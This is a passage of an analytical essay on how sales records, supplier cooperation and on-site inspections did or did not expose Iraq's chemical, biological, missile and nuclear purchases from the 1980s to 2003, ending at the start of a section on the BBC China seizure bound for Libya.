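UNMOVIC attributed the July admission to pressure from inspectors, who had been investigating the material balance of the growth media, among other things. Taylor acknowledged that Iraq's desire to end sanctions also played a part. The two causes are difficult to separate because the evidence had made an early end to sanctions less likely. But the content of the admission suggests that the purchase records mattered, because Iraq conceded roughly what the media implied, bulk production, and continued to deny anything that could not be inferred from the media.

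The sales records could not have exposed the filled weapons. Inspectors had already seen some of Iraq's biological weapons without recognising them. In October 1991 they supervised the destruction of dozens of empty bombs that Iraq had made for biological agents. The following year they counted fragments of biological warheads as chemical ones, because Iraq said they were chemical and the two types looked the same. Inspectors had fragments tested for biological agents only after the August admission, and the tests detected DNA from the anthrax bacterium.

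Inspectors also learned only in August that two civilian plants had made agents. One was a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah, which they had visited repeatedly since 1991 and judged legitimate because they saw no changes to its original design. The other was Al Fudaliyah, where nobody had taken samples. Kamel's defection revealed what four years of inspections and the sellers' records had not, but other inspectors cannot count on a similar defection.

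Sampling contributed little before 1995, partly because of how inspectors planned it. UNMOVIC judged that a broader plan could have improved their chances of finding traces earlier. Samples taken in 1996 from disposal sites at Al Hakam did contain elevated levels of anthrax spores.

According to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, a summary of a 2022 paper by former UNSCOM inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, on-site inspections could provide more timely and accurate information than any other source. The growth media case supports her in part, because UNSCOM's monitoring team found the 22 tonnes still in Iraq. Without that count, Iraq could have claimed that all the media were in storage awaiting use. But the count would not have revealed a shortage if the inspectors had not known how much Iraq had bought. They had the purchase total first, and it gave them a reason to distrust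 Iraq's hospital story, which they could not have tested by visiting hospitals.

### The missing media

Accounts differ on how much growth media Iraq imported. UNSCOM's April 1995 figure of nearly 39 tonnes covers what the import division bought in 1988. *The Trench* says Iraq imported 42 tonnes in total before 1991, of which 20 were missing. Both accounts say 22 tonnes were found. The later purchases that UNSCOM mentioned may explain the difference, although neither source says so. The Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says* reported 33 tons at the end of February 1995, when UNSCOM was still collecting information, and the newspaper later reported "at least 40 tons".

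These differences matter a great deal for a material balance, but not for the argument about hospitals, since even Barton's 10 tons would have lasted the hospitals about 50 years.

In March 1998 experts from 13 countries met Iraqi officials in Vienna to examine Iraq's latest declaration on its biological programme. Their report, UNSCOM (1998), found that the declaration omitted substantial quantities of growth media. Iraq said that it did not need to report some laboratory media, but the experts saw no clear line between media for the weapons programme and media for its forensic laboratory. They also criticised Iraq's account of how the media had been used, because Iraq had too few documents to support its estimates of how much agent it had produced and how many batches had failed.

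By then Iraq had a new explanation for part of the gap, saying that thieves had taken some of the media while staff were moving supplies out of the weapons sites before the war and back afterwards. The experts found that other evidence and interviews contradicted this.

Better sales records could not have replaced Iraq's missing production logs, because they would not have shown whether a drum of growth medium went into a successful batch, went into a failed one, or spoiled in storage. In January 1999 UNSCOM still could not present a material balance for the biological programme, and several governments had not yet answered its questions about Iraq's purchases for its weapons programmes.

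Others nevertheless estimated how much anthrax the missing media could have produced. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iraqi Chemical & Biological Weapons (CBW) Capabilities*, Iraq had possessed enough growth medium to make over 16,000 litres more anthrax than it had acknowledged, nearly twice the roughly 8,500 litres it had declared. This figure is an estimate of what Iraq could have made if all the remaining media had gone into anthrax and the batches had succeeded, not evidence that the anthrax existed. It was also not a firm upper limit, because Iraq had under-reported its imports.

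UNMOVIC later obtained some evidence that Iraq might have produced more than it declared, but concluded that Iraq appeared to have destroyed all its bulk agent in 1991. The Iraq Survey Group reached similar conclusions. The missing media had correctly indicated a hidden programme in 1995, but they were poor evidence of whether Iraq still had weapons several years later.

The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq decided in the 1990s to research and produce growth media at home, so inspectors might also have learned less from foreign sellers about any later programme. The group reported no direct evidence that this work served a weapons programme.

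## Suppliers and governments that held back information on Iraq

UNSCOM could count Iraq's missiles and discredit its story about the growth media because sellers or their governments shared sales figures. Inspectors had more trouble with Iraq's chemical and centrifuge purchases. From the mid-1980s Iraqi buyers hid more of their orders from exporting countries' governments, and after the Gulf War some governments would not disclose the sales they knew about.

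### Buying after export licensing began

In 1984 a UN mission found that chemical weapons had been used in the Iran–Iraq war. Several governments responded by requiring firms to get a licence before exporting certain chemicals. In 1985 some of them began to coordinate their rules through what became the Australia Group, which later extended its controls to chemical and biological equipment. Seven states set up a similar arrangement for missile technology in 1987.

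These controls hampered Iraq, as it later acknowledged. According to UNMOVIC, the chemical programme ran short of precursors and equipment, and the biological programme failed to buy fermentation equipment for a plant of its own. But Iraq kept buying by changing where it ordered, whose name it used and how it paid. Each change probably weakened a different part of the paper trail.

| Change in Iraq's purchases | Likely effect on records abroad |
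|---|---|
| Ordered from countries with weak licensing or none | The exporting government may have no licence file |
| Bought through brokers in third countries, on false end-user certificates | The manufacturer's file names the wrong buyer and country |
| Ordered through its oil industry or civilian ministries | The file names Iraq but gives a civilian purpose |
| Paid brokers in cash | No bank has a letter of credit or a transfer |
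| Bought more than it needed | The amount sold is a poor guide to the amount used |

Iraqi intelligence officers handled most of the cash and paid it out from Iraqi government offices abroad. UNMOVIC noted in its longer account that Iraq also tried to buy foreign companies to get their technology. A seller that the buyer partly owns is not an independent source, since the buyer may be able to influence what the seller records and whom it tells.

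UNMOVIC found that Iraq had bought over 1,000 tons of precursor chemicals through chains of brokers, equal to about 6 per cent of the 17,657 tons of imports that Iraq had declared by March 1994. The true share may have been larger, because inspectors were most likely to miss brokered purchases. Even so, most of the tonnage seems to have come through simpler channels, and somebody abroad should have had papers for it. The inspectors' main difficulty with these chemicals was getting access to those papers.

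UNMOVIC concluded that export licences could not fully prevent shipments to Iraq if governments granted them based only on end-user certificates. Someone also had to check on site where the goods had gone.

### The list of letters of credit

Iraq told UNSCOM that it had destroyed all documents on its past weapons programmes. In late 1993 UNSCOM suggested that Iraq bring together officials from the chemical programme to help one another remember details that inspectors could check. Iraq held two such seminars, the second with retired officials. Its declared imports then grew as follows, according to UNSCOM:

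| Date of declaration | Precursors imported (tons) | Chemical agents produced (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1993 | 13,221 | 4,340.5 |
| February 1994 | 15,037 | 4,340.5 |
| March 1994 | 17,657 | 4,340.5 |

Iraq's declared precursor imports rose by a third in five months, but its declared production of agent did not change. The declared ratio therefore rose from about three tons of precursors per ton of agent to about four. Waste or unused stocks could explain the difference, but so could undeclared production.

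UNSCOM found the March account more consistent than earlier ones and its order of magnitude credible. But it had also called the October information credible, before the import figure rose by 4,436 tons. The March account broke down imports by year and contract, and compared the chemicals available each year with the agents produced. This made internal contradictions easier to spot, but every number still came from Iraqi officials. UNSCOM said it could not verify the figures independently without supporting documents.

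In April 1994 a UNSCOM team went to Iraq to address this problem and obtained a hand-written list of letters of credit that Iraq had authorised for its chemical weapons programme. UNSCOM called this "a major breakthrough". Iraq claimed that the list covered every purchase it had made for the programme by letter of credit. The list could not have covered cash purchases, but inspectors could in principle check each entry with a foreign bank and a seller.

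UNSCOM reported two obstacles in October 1994. One was that some descriptions of the goods were too general. If an entry gave only "chemical products" and a sum of money (an invented example), inspectors could not tell whether Iraq had bought a chemical weapons precursor or a pesticide ingredient, or how many tons. They could not use the entry in a material balance until they had seen the seller's invoice or export licence. Banks have little need for such detail because they do not have to judge what a chemical is for.

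The other obstacle was that the governments of the alleged suppliers were slow to provide corroborating information. This made the vague descriptions much harder to resolve, because those governments could have led inspectors to the invoices and licences. UNSCOM did not say why they were reluctant. A government that confirmed an entry would have admitted that one of its firms had supplied a chemical weapons programme, possibly under a licence the government had granted. Some governments may also have had nothing to confirm, since the list came from Iraq and could have been wrong.

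UNSCOM needed answers from suppliers and governments for its future monitoring as well as for its account of the past. In February 1994 its inspectors tagged about 240 pieces of dual-use equipment that Iraq had bought under its chemical weapons programme, and they later told Iraq that it would have to destroy 44 of them. UNSCOM expected that with a verified list it could be certain it was monitoring all the relevant equipment. This was realistic, because inspectors had found a lot of undeclared equipment with the help of suppliers who did cooperate.

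In January 1999, nearly five years after Iraq handed over the list, UNSCOM was still waiting for replies from "a number of Governments" about Iraq's foreign purchases. UNSCOM reported this in its disarmament report, which the Security Council received with the United Nations' *Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives* (1999). The Council had required member states to give UNSCOM relevant information, but UNSCOM could only request it from them, without the power it had in Iraq to demand access to buildings and files. UNMOVIC later wrote that several important aspects of Iraq's purchases remained unclear because former suppliers and their governments were unwilling to disclose how much they had helped. Neither body named the governments, so outsiders cannot tell whether the missing replies concerned major or minor sellers.

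### What Germany revealed about Iraq's centrifuges

The IAEA similarly depended on foreign governments when it investigated Iraq's gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. In 1991 Iraq admitted to centrifuge research and development but not to plans for large-scale production.

In late 1990 Germany's economics ministry compiled a confidential report on German firms' part in arming Iraq, including its nuclear programme, according to the Los Angeles Times' *More German Firms Probably Aided Iraq Weapons Effort, Official Says* (1991). The Wall Street Journal published the names of three small companies that the report allegedly listed as suppliers of material usable in centrifuges. Inspectors, meanwhile, had to identify suppliers from equipment they found in Iraq. During their eighth inspection, in November 1991, Iraq persistently tried to hide who had made it, according to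 the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1992).

The German government then gave the IAEA details of what German companies had sold to Iraq, which prompted a ninth inspection in January 1992. The inspection report includes a German letter replying to the Agency's earlier findings. According to the letter, which the IAEA passed to the Security Council, a German company shipped Iraq 240,000 magnetic parts for centrifuge motors and 10,000 pieces of ring magnet material between January and May 1990. The customer was the State Electrical Industries Establishment in Baghdad, a plausible buyer of magnets for ordinary motors. Germany also let inspectors examine supporting documents and drawings at its foreign ministry in Bonn.

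Inspectors presented the evidence to Iraq's foreign minister and senior nuclear officials on 12 January, according to the wire report *U.N. Team Finds New Iraqi Nuclear Evidence* (1992). They asked why Iraq had not declared the goods during earlier inspections. The next day, after further short-notice visits, Iraqi officials admitted for the first time that Iraq had received them.

The quantities mattered because they did not fit Iraq's previous account. A UN spokesman said the information concerned essential components for 10,000 centrifuges, far more than a research project would need. Experts estimated that that many working centrifuges could have produced enough enriched uranium for three or four bombs a year. UNSCOM would make the same kind of argument about the growth media in 1995.

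The estimate of three or four bombs was for what Iraq might have achieved if it had assembled every machine, but the sales records could not show how many it had assembled. Iraq said it had destroyed the goods immediately after the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, and the spokesman acknowledged that this left the programme's progress unclear. Iraq also argued that it did not have to declare goods it had destroyed before nuclear inspections began. But the resolution required a declaration within fifteen days, so by Iraq's own account the goods still existed when the duty to declare them took effect.

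During the same inspection, Iraq declared that it had bought 100 tonnes of maraging steel, a very strong alloy. According to the IAEA, it had previously declared only 3.25 tonnes. The Agency calculated that 100 tonnes would have been enough for several thousand centrifuge rotors and their internal fittings. Iraq said it had not been obliged to declare the steel because it had lost its special properties when it was melted. In the IAEA's account, Iraq disclosed the steel in addition to what it admitted about the German goods. Iraq may have volunteered the purchase because it did not know what else Germany had told the inspectors.

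Iraq also ordered 15 machine tools from a European manufacturer, and the IAEA had evidence that at least five were for making centrifuge parts. The manufacturer made sample parts to show what its machines could do, and German authorities seized the samples at Frankfurt airport on their way back to Iraq. The five machines never arrived. Iraq said the other ten were the ones inspectors had sealed at the Badr State Establishment, but those machines showed little sign of use, and inspectors found no evidence of centrifuge work in metal shavings from some of them. The IAEA could not confirm that they were the machines Iraq had ordered for the programme. A delivery list with serial numbers would probably have settled the machines' identity, as it did for most of the missiles.

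### Where Iraq's help ended

At the tenth inspection, Iraq appeared to the IAEA to have begun cooperating rather than merely reacting to questions. Iraqi officials helped inspectors understand the codes they had used to classify parts of the nuclear programme. By the twelfth inspection, in May and June 1992, the IAEA had concluded that Iraq's government had decided not to identify the suppliers of its centrifuge materials and components. Iraqi officials also tried to limit photographs and seals, and said their earlier cooperation had brought no relief from sanctions. The Agency called the suppliers a "grey area" and said it would have to find the information by other means. In July its inspectors were still collecting contract numbers to trace the makers of Iraq's centrifuge-related furnaces and welding equipment.

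Some of what Iraq obtained abroad would have left little trace in sales records anyway. In 1987 it bought part of the German machine-tool company H+H Metalform, which supplied its missile and centrifuge programmes with equipment, components and on-site advice. A German court convicted senior company officials of export violations after a trial that began in 1994. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, published by exportcontrols.info, says that much of the public account of H+H's role comes from that trial and from interviews. It also reports a German centrifuge specialist's recollection that a colleague asked him in spring 1989 about working with Iraq. Customs would have had no record of a private conversation like that.

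Sellers' records, such as the centrifuge suppliers' files, could not reveal plans that required no new purchases. After Hussein Kamel's defection, Iraq invited the IAEA to collect previously withheld information, according to the IAEA's *The Implementation of United Nations Security Council Resolutions 687, 707 and 715* (1995). Inspectors learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had begun a crash programme to make a bomb from highly enriched uranium that it already held under IAEA safeguards, as exportcontrols.info reports.

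By December 1998, no key nuclear disarmament issues remained in Iraq, according to a document published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. But Iraq's progress on centrifuges was still uncertain because of a lack of documents.

### Why inspectors kept suppliers' names secret

Ekéus decided not to name any of Iraq's foreign suppliers publicly. He expected them to cooperate in return, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq List Censored to Protect the Innocent and the Helpful*. Their answers often revealed the middlemen and front companies between a seller and Iraq.

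According to UNMOVIC, member states also provided their most sensitive information only after they were satisfied that the inspectors were keeping earlier information safe. An early leak could therefore have prevented the inspectors from getting the data they needed most.

Suppliers had several reasons to want secrecy. German firms that had helped Iraq's nuclear programme later said they had not revealed their activities in the 1990s because they feared Iraqi retaliation, according to exportcontrols.info. Ewen Buchanan of the UN inspection office raised the problem of liability, asking whether a company should be held responsible if it thought it was selling a fermenter to a brewery and the equipment ended up in a weapons programme. Even a lawful sale could look bad. Deutsche Welle reported that Siemens had to defend the delivery of a medical device with a possible nuclear use, although the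 UN sanctions committee and the German export office had approved the sale.

Hans Blix faced the question of whether to name suppliers both as head of the IAEA and later as head of UNMOVIC. In October 1991 he indicated that the IAEA would name companies that had knowingly helped Iraq's nuclear programme. IAEA officials warned at the time that separating illegal sales from harmless trade would take closer scrutiny. When the Agency published the German letter about the magnets, the text gave quantities and dates but identified the seller only as a German company.

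By December 2002 Blix opposed publishing the names of any suppliers. Iraq had just submitted a declaration of 11,807 pages, which mostly repeated information about purchases before 1991. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Security Council's only copy went to the United States, which made duplicates for the other four permanent members. UN inspectors removed the technical details of weapons and the names of foreign suppliers from the version they prepared for the ten elected members. Blix said that if inspectors published the names, "they would never get another foreign supplier to give them any information".

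### The case against secrecy

Secrecy protected cooperative suppliers, but it also shielded firms and governments from public scrutiny. A former inspector recalled that Iraqi documents from 1996 and 1997 were full of suppliers' names, front companies and letters of credit. The UN never published these names, except for several it accidentally revealed in a 1999 report.

Between 1985 and 1989 the American Type Culture Collection, a biological supply firm in Maryland, sold Iraq strains of anthrax and other dangerous germs. Some orders were in the name of the University of Baghdad, but according to Iraqi records the military paid for all of them. The accidental disclosures also identified two European firms that sold the growth media. The public could have used such details to judge how much a seller should have known and whether export rules had been too lax.

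Prosecutors could use evidence that the public could not see, and Germany hoped to use the inspectors' findings against firms that had broken its export laws. In April 1995 a British member of parliament asked which Western companies had supplied Iraq with materials for biological weapons. The minister, David Davis, declined to comment in detail and said that any substantiated offence would be a matter for the courts (Hansard, 1995). But most of the deals Iraq declared had been legal when the firms made them, so courts could not consider them. Voters might still have wanted to know about those sales, because their governments had allowed them.

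The United States was one such government. In 1994 the Senate Banking Committee concluded that the country had licensed exports of dual-use materials that helped Iraq develop chemical, biological and missile programmes. The Reagan and Bush administrations approved licences for over $600 million of advanced technology between 1986 and 1990. Susan Wright, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thought that all five permanent members of the Security Council probably had companies on Iraq's list. If she was right, publishing the full declaration could have embarrassed the same governments that received it in 2002.

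There was reason for caution about Iraq's list in particular, because Council members suspected that Iraq might have named prestigious companies, or firms connected to government officials, to embarrass their countries. Inspectors would have had to check each name before publishing it, and for many purchases they could do this only with help from the governments concerned.

Inspectors kept suppliers' names secret in exchange for information, but UNSCOM also withheld the names of governments that never replied to it. The argument for secrecy is weaker for these governments, though UNSCOM may have hoped they would still answer. They could ignore its questions for years without having to explain themselves in public.

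Blix's warning that suppliers would stop talking was plausible, but the accidental disclosures were a poor test of it. They came in 1999, after the inspectors had left, when UNSCOM had little opportunity in Iraq to use new information from a supplier.

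## The system for notifying exports to Iraq, 1996–2003

Inspectors tracing Iraq's pre-1991 purchases depended on old files that some sellers and governments would not share. For future trade, the Security Council wanted governments to report each sale before the goods left. It asked for such a system in Resolution 715 of October 1991, but Iraq did not accept that resolution until November 1993, and the Council received a finished plan only in December 1995. It approved the plan unanimously on 27 March 1996 in Resolution 1051, which was binding on all states.

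UN sanctions still barred most sales to Iraq. The plan's drafters intended the system mainly for the period after sanctions, and they wanted it running before the Council lifted them. Until then, a Council committee continued to decide on each request to sell listed goods to Iraq. The system was also useful immediately, because Iraq was already legally importing some dual-use goods, such as vaccines. Trade was likely to increase, because the Council had agreed in 1995 to let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian supplies.

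### Two notices for one sale

The plan, which the UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995 from the Chairman* (1995) sets out in full, did not create an international licence. Each government could decide for itself whether to license its exporters, but it had to tell the UN what they intended to sell. The procedure was as follows:

1. Iraq filed a form at the UN's monitoring centre in Baghdad, as early in the purchase as possible. The form named the supplier, the goods, the end user and the expected shipping date.
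2. The centre forwarded the form to a joint unit of UNSCOM and the IAEA in New York, which gave the sale a unique number.
3. Iraq passed the number on to the supplier and had to make sure that the supplier understood its part in the process.
4. The supplier's government sent the joint unit its own form, also before shipment.
5. The joint unit combined the two forms with Iraq's declarations and the results of inspections.
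6. Inspectors in Iraq tagged the goods and checked that they were at the site Iraq had named.

The number helped the joint unit match forms that described the same goods differently. For example, Iraq might write "mixing tank" where the seller wrote "reactor vessel". A government's form without a number could also be a sign that Iraq had not reported the purchase.

UNSCOM and the IAEA had already listed the relevant goods in their monitoring plans. The lists covered dual-use items and some specialised military goods that Iraq could still legally own. Iraq had to report everything on them, including goods described only in general terms. Exporting governments had to report only the items that the lists identified specifically, so a missing form from an exporting government was not always suspicious.

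| Exporting government reports | Iraq reports | What inspectors could infer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | They know of the sale and can check the goods |
| Yes | No | Iraq may be hiding the import, or the sale may have fallen through |
| No | Yes | The exporter may have had no duty to report, or the goods may have come through a third country |
| No | No | Nothing, unless they find the goods or receive a tip |

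To discourage sales that neither side reported, the plan allowed inspectors to presume that any unreported item they found was for banned weapons and to have it destroyed. Iraq therefore risked losing even harmless goods if it failed to report them.

The drafters also expected some goods to reach Iraq through third countries. A country along the route had to notify the joint unit if it learned that a cargo's destination had changed to Iraq, so a diversion it did not discover could go unreported. The inspectors' main safeguard was their right to search any Iraqi entry point without notice and to have Iraq hold a shipment until they could open it.

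If Iraq bought more of an item than its civilian needs could explain, UNSCOM or the IAEA would first tell it to stop. The joint unit would then advise all states not to accept new orders. UNSCOM had compared Iraq's purchases of growth media with its civilian needs in 1995, seven years after Iraq bought them. The notification system let it make this comparison before goods arrived. Iraq also had to keep contracts, shipping documents and letters of credit for each import, so inspectors would have the kinds of records that Iraq claimed to have destroyed for its earlier purchases.

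The drafters said that no other export control at the time came with such rights to inspect the buyer. States that adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol also report certain nuclear exports, but only after shipment. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Approves Export/Import Monitoring Mechanism* (1996), Russia's delegate stressed that the Iraqi system did not set a precedent, and Egypt's was concerned that it had no end date.

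### What inspectors found in 1996–1998

By April 1998 the system had been running for 18 months, according to UNSCOM (1998). In the previous six months the joint unit had received notices of about 50 intended sales, or roughly two a week, most of them under the oil-for-food arrangement. Even at that rate, UNSCOM reported that it would need significantly more resources to follow its procedures fully. The number of notices probably grew afterwards, because in February 1998 the Council had raised the limit on Iraq's oil sales to $5.256 billion per 180 days (Congressional Research Service, *Iraq-Kuwait*, 2003).

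The 50 sales include only those that somebody reported. UNSCOM was generally satisfied with exporting governments' cooperation but found that they still did not fully understand what to report. The instructions in UNSCOM and the IAEA's *Handbook for notifications of exports to Iraq* (1996) filled two volumes. Some listed items did not appear in any other arms control agreement, and some descriptions were vague. The chemical list also covered mixtures, so an exporter could have read it as including ordinary consumer products. In January 1999 UNSCOM proposed telling governments that they did not need to report listed chemicals in cosmetics, medicines, soaps and paints.

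UNMOVIC later reported no evidence that Iraq had tried to use any declared import in a banned programme between 1996 and 1998. This finding is encouraging but limited, because most of the reported goods were humanitarian supplies and Iraq knew that inspectors would check them. A state that planned to misuse an item would also have had little reason to declare it.

Inspectors also noticed several cases of Iraqi facilities obtaining listed goods outside the system. Iraq said the facilities had bought the goods from private trading companies on what it called the "local market". A facility that bought this way could truthfully say it had imported nothing, since the trader had dealt with the foreign seller. The arrangement resembled Iraq's use of foreign brokers in the 1980s, except that the middleman was now inside Iraq.

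Iraq still had to report listed imports, whether a ministry or a private firm bought them. But it had done little to bind private firms. The monitoring plan had required it to pass a law by November 1991 prohibiting everyone under its jurisdiction from taking part in banned weapons activity, and it still had not done so in January 1999. UNMOVIC saw the local market as a sign that private entrepreneurs and their networks were taking over purchasing that government bodies had previously done.

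UNMOVIC credits inspectors with noticing these purchases and does not mention mismatched notices. Besides checking reported goods, the export/import group visited facilities throughout Iraq to look for undeclared imports. The group had five inspectors in October 1998, according to UNSCOM (1998), and carried out about 70 inspections in the last months before the UN withdrew.

Other inspection teams kept finding equipment and materials that Iraq should have declared. In late 1998, according to UNSCOM, they found storage vessels, valves, filter presses, a fermenter control unit and growth media. UNSCOM does not say which of these Iraq had imported since 1996, so they cannot all count as failures of the notification system.

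The penalty for not declaring goods was milder in practice than in the plan. By October 1998 inspectors had simply tagged most of the undeclared chemical equipment and materials they had found. In January 1999 UNSCOM said it had the right to destroy unreported imports if Iraq gave no adequate explanation, and it may have considered a purchase on the local market adequate. Tagging let inspectors monitor the equipment without harming civilian industry, but it also meant that Iraq lost little by not declaring it.

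Inspectors mostly checked goods at the end user's site, and UNSCOM recommended stronger checks where goods entered the country. *The Ongoing Monitoring System*, which defends Iraq's conduct, claims that Iraq cooperated fully and that inspectors also visited private traders and spent days at each entry point. Both accounts may be accurate, since inspectors who spent several days at an entry point would not see what came through during the rest of the year.

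### Half a system, 1999–2002

Iraq stopped sending notices on 15 December 1998. UN inspectors left the next day, shortly before American and British air strikes began. Exporting governments continued to report, and UNMOVIC put a revised list of goods into force in July 2001. In 2002 the Council lifted UN controls on purely civilian goods and adopted a separate list of items that needed closer review.

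For nearly four years, the joint unit received only one form for each sale, and it had nobody in Iraq to look at the goods. A government's form could show that a firm intended to ship a pump to a particular factory, but not whether the pump had arrived or was still there.

Iraq kept filling in its own forms but did not send them until shortly before inspections resumed in November 2002, when it also handed over its overdue declarations. The forms were still somewhat useful, because Iraq could not be sure which purchases exporters had already reported. But inspectors had missed the chance to tag the goods on arrival.

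Iraq had also bought some biological and chemical goods without UN authorisation, including DNA sequencers and corrosion-resistant equipment. It declared most of them in October 2002. UNMOVIC found that Iraq had used the equipment for permitted purposes.

Iraq's missile purchases were more serious. Between 1999 and 2002, its main missile establishment imported at least 380 engines from the SA-2 (Volga) anti-aircraft missile. It bought them through a state trading company, a private Iraqi trader and a foreign trading company. The engines were for the Al Samoud 2, a surface-to-surface missile that UNMOVIC ruled unlawful in February 2003. The state trading company also helped buy parts and equipment for missile guidance systems.

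In November 1997, before it left Iraq, UNSCOM told Iraq not to use certain Volga parts in surface-to-surface missiles because they could help it exceed the 150-kilometre limit. Iraq rejected the instruction. It gave the range of the original Al Samoud as 149 kilometres, and UNSCOM acknowledged that no technical boundary separated missiles just below the limit from those just above it. Even complete paperwork on the engines therefore could not have shown whether the missile was legal.

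Iraq's missing notices probably do not explain why the engines got through, since both forms would likely have been missing for the engines even if Iraq had kept sending notices. UNMOVIC does not say whether any exporting government reported them. A seller that knew it was breaking the embargo had little reason to inform its government, and the foreign trading company may have concealed the destination from the original supplier. Iraq maintained that its missile was legal, but reporting the engines would have meant admitting that it had violated sanctions.

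The absence of inspectors probably mattered more. In October 1998 UNSCOM was monitoring 63 missile sites, with regular visits and cameras at key stages of production. Inspectors might have missed some engines, but hundreds of engines would have been hard to hide at plants they visited often. Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), and UNMOVIC ruled against the missile about three months later.

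### Did Iraq need all three controls?

In 2005, given the weakness of end-user certificates, UNMOVIC considered three measures necessary for sufficient confidence: effective export controls in every potential supplier country, an international system for reporting exports and imports, and on-site verification. UNSCOM had similarly written in 1995 that no part of its monitoring would be sufficient by itself.

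Iraq's purchases over the years offer a rough test, because the controls changed several times.

| Period | Limits on sales | Notices | UNSCOM or UNMOVIC in Iraq | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s to 1990 | Licences in some countries | None | No | Iraq bought over 1,000 tons of precursors through brokers |
| 1991–1995 | UN sanctions | None | Yes | Iraq bought missile guidance parts, but UNMOVIC had no evidence that it used them |
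| 1996–1998 | UN sanctions | From both sides | Yes | Inspectors found no misuse of declared imports, but some unreported purchases |
| 1999–2002 | UN sanctions | From exporters only | No, until November 2002 | Iraq imported at least 380 engines for a banned missile |

There is strong evidence that licences alone are not enough. Iraq got around them with false certificates before 1990, and got around the much stricter UN sanctions after 1998. The table also supports the case for inspection, since the worst known results came when inspectors were absent. UNMOVIC, as an inspection body, had an interest in this conclusion, but the engine purchases are hard to dismiss.

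The case for notices is weaker. Notices from both sides operated only while inspectors were in Iraq, and notices and inspections stopped at almost the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. UNMOVIC cites no case in which a mismatch between two forms exposed a hidden import. The notices probably helped most by letting inspectors use their time well. UNSCOM's biological team found the joint unit's reviews of planned imports valuable for identifying activities that might need a visit. Inspectors who knew which goods Iraq had reported could also recognise the ones it had not.

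It is also unclear whether all three controls together would have been enough under normal trade. Between 1996 and 1998 inspectors had few sales to follow, and a committee had to approve sales of listed goods in advance. Germany's delegate predicted in 1996 that the system would have its full effect only after sanctions ended, but the inspectors left for the last time in March 2003, while sanctions were still in force. UNMOVIC's condition that every potential supplier must control its exports is hard to meet, because Iraq had previously moved its orders to countries with weak rules.

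Normal trade would have required a much larger operation. UNSCOM estimated in January 1999 that future monitoring would need over 350 staff, up from just over 200, not counting any additional resources for the export/import system.

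## The BBC China seizure and Libya's nuclear programme

Export notices like those for Iraq would not have revealed Libya's purchases of gas centrifuge parts in 2002 and 2003, because the exporter apparently did not know where the parts were really going. A Malaysian factory made them, and its papers showed deliveries only to Dubai. In October 2003 Italian and American authorities removed five containers of the parts from the BBC China, a German-owned ship on its way to Libya. Two months later Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme. American officials gave the seizure much of the credit, but some international inspectors disputed this.

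### Libya's order

Starting in the 1970s, Abdul Qadeer Khan built a network of foreign suppliers to equip Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme. According to *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, he later used the network to sell nuclear technology for profit to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes almost twenty years of contact between Khan and Libya. Khan first offered to sell centrifuge technology in January 1984, but Libya judged it too demanding and declined. Talks between 1989 and 1991 led to a deal for information on an early model, the L-1, but Libyan officials felt the information was not worth what they had paid. Libya returned to the network in 1995 and received 20 assembled L-1s in 1997, with parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two of a more advanced model,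 the L-2. It then ordered the supporting equipment for a whole enrichment plant and 5,000 L-2s, a number it later raised to 10,000.

RUSI estimates that a plant of this size needed about a million parts. Khan's network divided Libya's order among suppliers, so the order would have been harder to recognise from one country's files than Iraq's centrifuge plans had been from Germany's. The IAEA listed 13 countries through which the network obtained parts and equipment.

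Even the price was uncertain. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, recalled that the agency believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. When it gave the Libyans this figure, they said they thought the price was $200 million.

### Parts from Malaysia

Khan's associate B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, placed part of the order with Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a Malaysian company that machined parts for cars and the oil industry. Most of what is publicly known about this order comes from the Royal Malaysia Police's *Press Release by Inspector General of Police in Relation to Investigation* (2004). The police had access to SCOPE's files and staff and also relied on Tahir's statements. Their report defends SCOPE and Malaysia at length, and SCOPE's majority shareholder was the prime minister's son.

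The contract was worth about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million. SCOPE bought 300 tons of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of a German metals company and made 14 types of component. It sent them to Dubai in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003.

In April 2002 Tahir arranged for SCOPE to hire a technical consultant, Urs Tinner, whose father had allegedly dealt with Khan since the 1980s. Tinner took back his drawings whenever a component was finished and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He told staff that he was protecting trade secrets, and they believed him. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his own personnel file.

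SCOPE's remaining papers were inconsistent about who the customer was. According to the police, all four consignments went to Aryash Trading Company in Dubai, but the Taipei Times reported that SCOPE's parent company identified the buyer as another Dubai firm, Gulf Technical Industries. The police also found a delivery note addressed to Gulf Technical Industries, but SCOPE had sent those goods to a third firm, Desert Electrical Equipment Factory, on Tinner's instructions. The note is dated August 2002, four months before the first of the four consignments. The police did not say whether it recorded a fifth delivery, which would affect any count of the parts.

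Paul Griffin, who ran Gulf Technical Industries, denied buying anything from Malaysia. In the Mail & Guardian's *'I was framed'* (2004), he said the ship's bill of lading would prove that he was not involved in the order. An address on a delivery note shows only where the sender was told to send the goods, and Tinner could have given SCOPE any address.

None of the papers mentioned Libya. The police found no document showing that SCOPE had exported the parts to Libya, and said that only Tahir and Tinner knew of the arrangements for the rest of the journey. RUSI describes goods in Khan's trade being held and repackaged in free trade zones, but the parts on the BBC China were still in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, so anyone who opened the containers could identify the manufacturer. Inspectors in Iraq had also identified suppliers from labels and crates.

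### How the authorities found the cargo

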